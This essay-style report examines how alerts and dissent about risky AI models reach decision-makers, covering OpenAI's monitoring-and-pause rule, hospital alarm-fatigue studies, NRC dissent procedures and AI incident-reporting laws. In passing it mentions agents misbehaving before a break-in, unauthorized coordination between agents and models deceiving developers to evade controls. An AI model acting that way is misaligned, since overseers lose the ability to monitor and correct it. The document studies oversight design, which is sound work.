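Under the new rule, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring turns up worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended the rule to all use of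 Astra with tools.

The argument for such a default is that a needless pause usually does much less harm than a missed danger. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real warning does 200. If a share *p* of alerts is real, pausing for every alert does an average of 1 − *p* units of harm per alert, while ignoring them all does 200*p*. Pausing does less harm when *p* is more than 1/201, so the company should pause if more than about one alert in 200 is real, even if almost all of its pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

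Only the ratio of the two losses matters, and it is likely to be smaller for a launch. If a week's delay loses 2, an irreversible launch of a flawed model loses 100, and a week is enough to settle the question, holding the launch is worthwhile when more than one warning in 50 is right. An executive should then hold the launch even if she thinks the warning has only a 5% chance of being right.

The half hour for checking greatly reduces the cost of the rule. Imagine that a monitor raises 3,650 false severe alerts a year, or ten a day, and 10 real ones a year. If each needless pause costs 1 unit and pausing for a real alert prevents a loss of 200, pausing for every alert would cost 3,650 to prevent a loss of 2,000. If responders can clear nine out of ten false alerts in half an hour, only 365 needless pauses remain, and the company still prevents the whole loss. But if tired responders also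 wrongly clear eight of the ten real alerts, the pauses prevent a loss of only 400, barely more than they cost.

The new rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alert. On June 27, OpenAI's responders could explain an alert by tracing it to a hacking test, which is different from showing that it was false. If an explanation is enough to clear an alert, the new rule would not have stopped that test. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. The list would leave less to the responders' judgment.

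The rule could also make pauses much faster. If both steps meet their targets, a pause begins within an hour, whereas OpenAI took about five and a half hours on July 19. California alleges a two-hour delay on September 20, after the rule was in place. If the allegation is accurate and the rule covered that run, OpenAI exceeded its own limit. The allegation is the only public evidence so far of how the rule works under pressure.

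日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an OpenAI system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the instruction, so the system doesn't shorten the hours people may spend deciding whether to give it. The automatic stop avoids that delay, but only for an event OpenAI has defined in advance.

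Other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August. It was building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page. It had also promised to clarify who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or restart it. OpenAI's early restart of the hacking tests in July showed that the authority to restart deserves as much care as the authority to pause.

The rule applies to training, tests and internal use of models, so it does not help a tester who has an unresolved doubt the day before a launch. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Staff who want to continue a run would then have to argue that it is safe, whereas Challenger's engineers had to argue that the launch was unsafe. OpenAI calls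 full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is not yet a working rule.

### What happened to alerts in a hospital

Hospitals have much more experience sending urgent findings to busy people. In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Hardeep Singh and colleagues studied a US veterans' medical center with an advanced electronic records system. When a scan showed something seriously abnormal, the system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. The researchers followed 1,196 alerts to see whether anyone opened them within two weeks and acted on them within four.

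Clinicians didn't open 18% of the alerts in time, and 7.7% of the patients received no timely follow-up. Opening an alert made little difference to follow-up, which was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An AI company that checks only whether an executive has opened a report would therefore learn little about whether she will act on it.

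When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that nobody followed up in time were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). Each clinician may have assumed that the other would deal with the result. When the radiologist also spoke to a clinician directly, the odds that nobody followed up in time were 88% lower.

The researchers did not assign these methods at random. Some alerts may have gone to two clinicians because several people were sharing the patient's care, which makes mistakes more likely anyway. Radiologists may have telephoned about the most frightening scans, which any doctor would have acted on. The range of estimates for alerting a second clinician also comes close to no effect. Still, the study does not support the common idea that copying in more people makes a warning safer.

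This matters for OpenAI's rule because if safety, security and research staff all receive a page, each team may expect another to order the pause. OpenAI has promised clearer ownership of such incidents. The simplest version would be to name one person per alert, and a second who takes over if the first doesn't respond within a few minutes. A default to pause also offers some protection that the hospital lacked. Two doctors there each waited for the other, and neither treated the patient, but if OpenAI finishes its automatic shutdown, the test will stop when nobody responds.

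The number of alerts also matters. In a later survey by Singh and colleagues (2013), 2,590 primary care doctors in the veterans' health system reported receiving a median of 63 alerts a day. About 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively, and 30% said they had missed test results, which delayed a patient's care. People who receive mostly unimportant alerts learn to skim them, which is called alarm fatigue.

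A company can limit alarm fatigue by paging people only for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does, and sending the rest to a queue. But this depends on accurate severity ratings. An automated system that rates a new kind of misbehavior as minor will keep it away from people who might have recognized it. To catch such mistakes, staff could read a random sample of the low-rated alerts each week. The company could also mix a few realistic test alerts in with the real ones and measure how many of the tests are wrongly cleared by responders.

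### Getting a dissent to the top

Some warnings are expert disagreements that no monitor would detect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had two formal procedures for these disagreements. The procedures differ mostly in timing.

The first is for draft decisions. An employee who is asked to sign off on a document can refuse and attach written reasons, which the manager who signs the document must consider first. The second, called a differing professional opinion, lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already taken. A panel reviews the employee's argument and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can help choose one member of the panel and can appeal the decision.

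In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the second procedure. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that important equipment would withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, and by the time it rejected his appeal, more than a year had passed since he filed. Whether or not Peck was right, the procedure gave him a hearing and a written answer but did not require the plant to stop running during the review, and it ran throughout.

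An AI company that releases a model every few weeks could not use a procedure that takes a year. A procedure that records objections on the release form would suit it better, because the chief executive would see them before signing. The form could have a line for each testing team, with room for a refusal and its reasons. The chief executive could still sign, but she could not later say that nobody had told her. The testers would have to see the form before the company commits to the release, or their objections would reach her before she signs but too late to change the decision.

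Formal procedures do not remove the fear of punishment. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisals against employees who had raised differing views, some of those employees believed that doing so had damaged their careers. Such beliefs are hard to check, since a poor appraisal may have another cause, but they can deter others from speaking up even if they are mistaken.

Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed another route in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*. An internal audit team would continually assess how a company manages risk, stay independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. A tester whose report had stalled with a product manager could take it to the auditors, who would not need the chief executive's permission to tell the board.

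Schuett acknowledges that these benefits have little empirical support, that auditors add friction, and that they may lack the skill to spot technical risks. In the deaf-effect experiments, people also tended to discount a messenger they saw as an opponent. The audit team would probably be better at finding, between launches, where findings fail to reach decision-makers than at getting a single warning through the night before a launch. For example, auditors could pick ten old findings and trace who received each one and when.

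Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. Its staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or by name, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

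This channel is for breaches of the policy, however, so it has no obvious place for a tester's objection that a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules. Anthropic's rules also require it to share complete, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which may help her more. Testers among them can check whether their findings appear and are summarized accurately. That could reveal that a finding was misrouted without the tester or the executive knowing, though perhaps only after the decision.

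California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at the developers of the most powerful models. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least quarterly.

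The monthly update would tell a tester whether anyone is looking into her report. This could prevent misunderstandings like the one over Columbia, when engineers who wanted photographs of the shuttle thought managers had refused their request, although those managers had not known who was asking. But a month is longer than the decision window in the earlier hypothetical release, and a quarterly summary could reach the directors after two launches.

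The law also leaves some people out. An engineer who stumbles on a flaw outside her normal work may not count as someone who manages safety risks, although other California law protects employees who report illegal acts. Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. If four people ran the test that a complaint describes, their manager can probably guess who wrote it. The protection is too new for anyone to know whether it makes people more willing to speak.

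### Deadlines for telling outsiders

Lawmakers have also set deadlines for companies to report serious incidents to a government. This lets a finding reach officials without depending on executives' goodwill, at least once an incident has happened.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
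| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use by companies that signed it |

The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and most kinds of incident involve harm that has already occurred. A tester's warning that a model might do harm does not start a deadline. A report will therefore usually come too late to affect the release, although it may help the company's competitors and the next release.

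The Hugging Face break-in shows how little these deadlines can do about early signals. OpenAI announced its responsibility two days after the alert that led it to investigate, so none of the deadlines in the table would have made it announce sooner. The delay came before the alert, during the weeks when staff had seen agents misbehaving but nobody had recognized an incident. OpenAI describes an internal process in which it first judges whether an event counts as a safety incident and then whether the law requires a report, so a signal that isn't judged to be an incident is never considered for reporting.

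The rules are also poorly suited to models that a company never sells. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, and how far it covers purely internal use is disputed. OpenAI's framework for meeting these laws covers its released models and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face break-in may have brought it within the European rules, but another break-in might involve only unreleased models.

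SB 53 comes closer to filling this gap because it applies to powerful models whether or not they are on sale. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

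A report also has to reach someone who can act. Under SB 53, the emergency office collects reports but cannot order a company to withdraw a model, while the attorney general can seek fines. Of the bodies that receive reports under the two laws already in force, only the European Commission can itself have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also restrict a model's sale. It has had these powers only since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models.

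### When the leader still says yes

Each of these designs lets someone overrule a finding. This is partly unavoidable because warnings are often wrong, and somebody must be able to restart work after a false alarm. But a design can make it harder for a leader to approve a release against advice. At OpenAI, if the chief executive rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, that decision stands unless the board reverses it. If the board had to approve any launch the group opposed, its inaction would block the launch instead of allowing it.

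Anthropic requires the approval of two bodies that don't run the company in one special case, when a launch depends on comparisons with competitors. The same requirement could be extended to any release that a testing team formally opposes. Directors would then review the launches where their judgment matters most, without having to review every launch. They might still approve everything, especially if they get the papers two days before a launch date that customers already know.

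When Anthropic starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between two Risk Reports, it also commits to explaining in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This can't change the original decision, but an executive who expects to explain it in public a few months later has a reason to take a warning seriously. The review would be more useful if it also listed the objections she rejected and when she received them.
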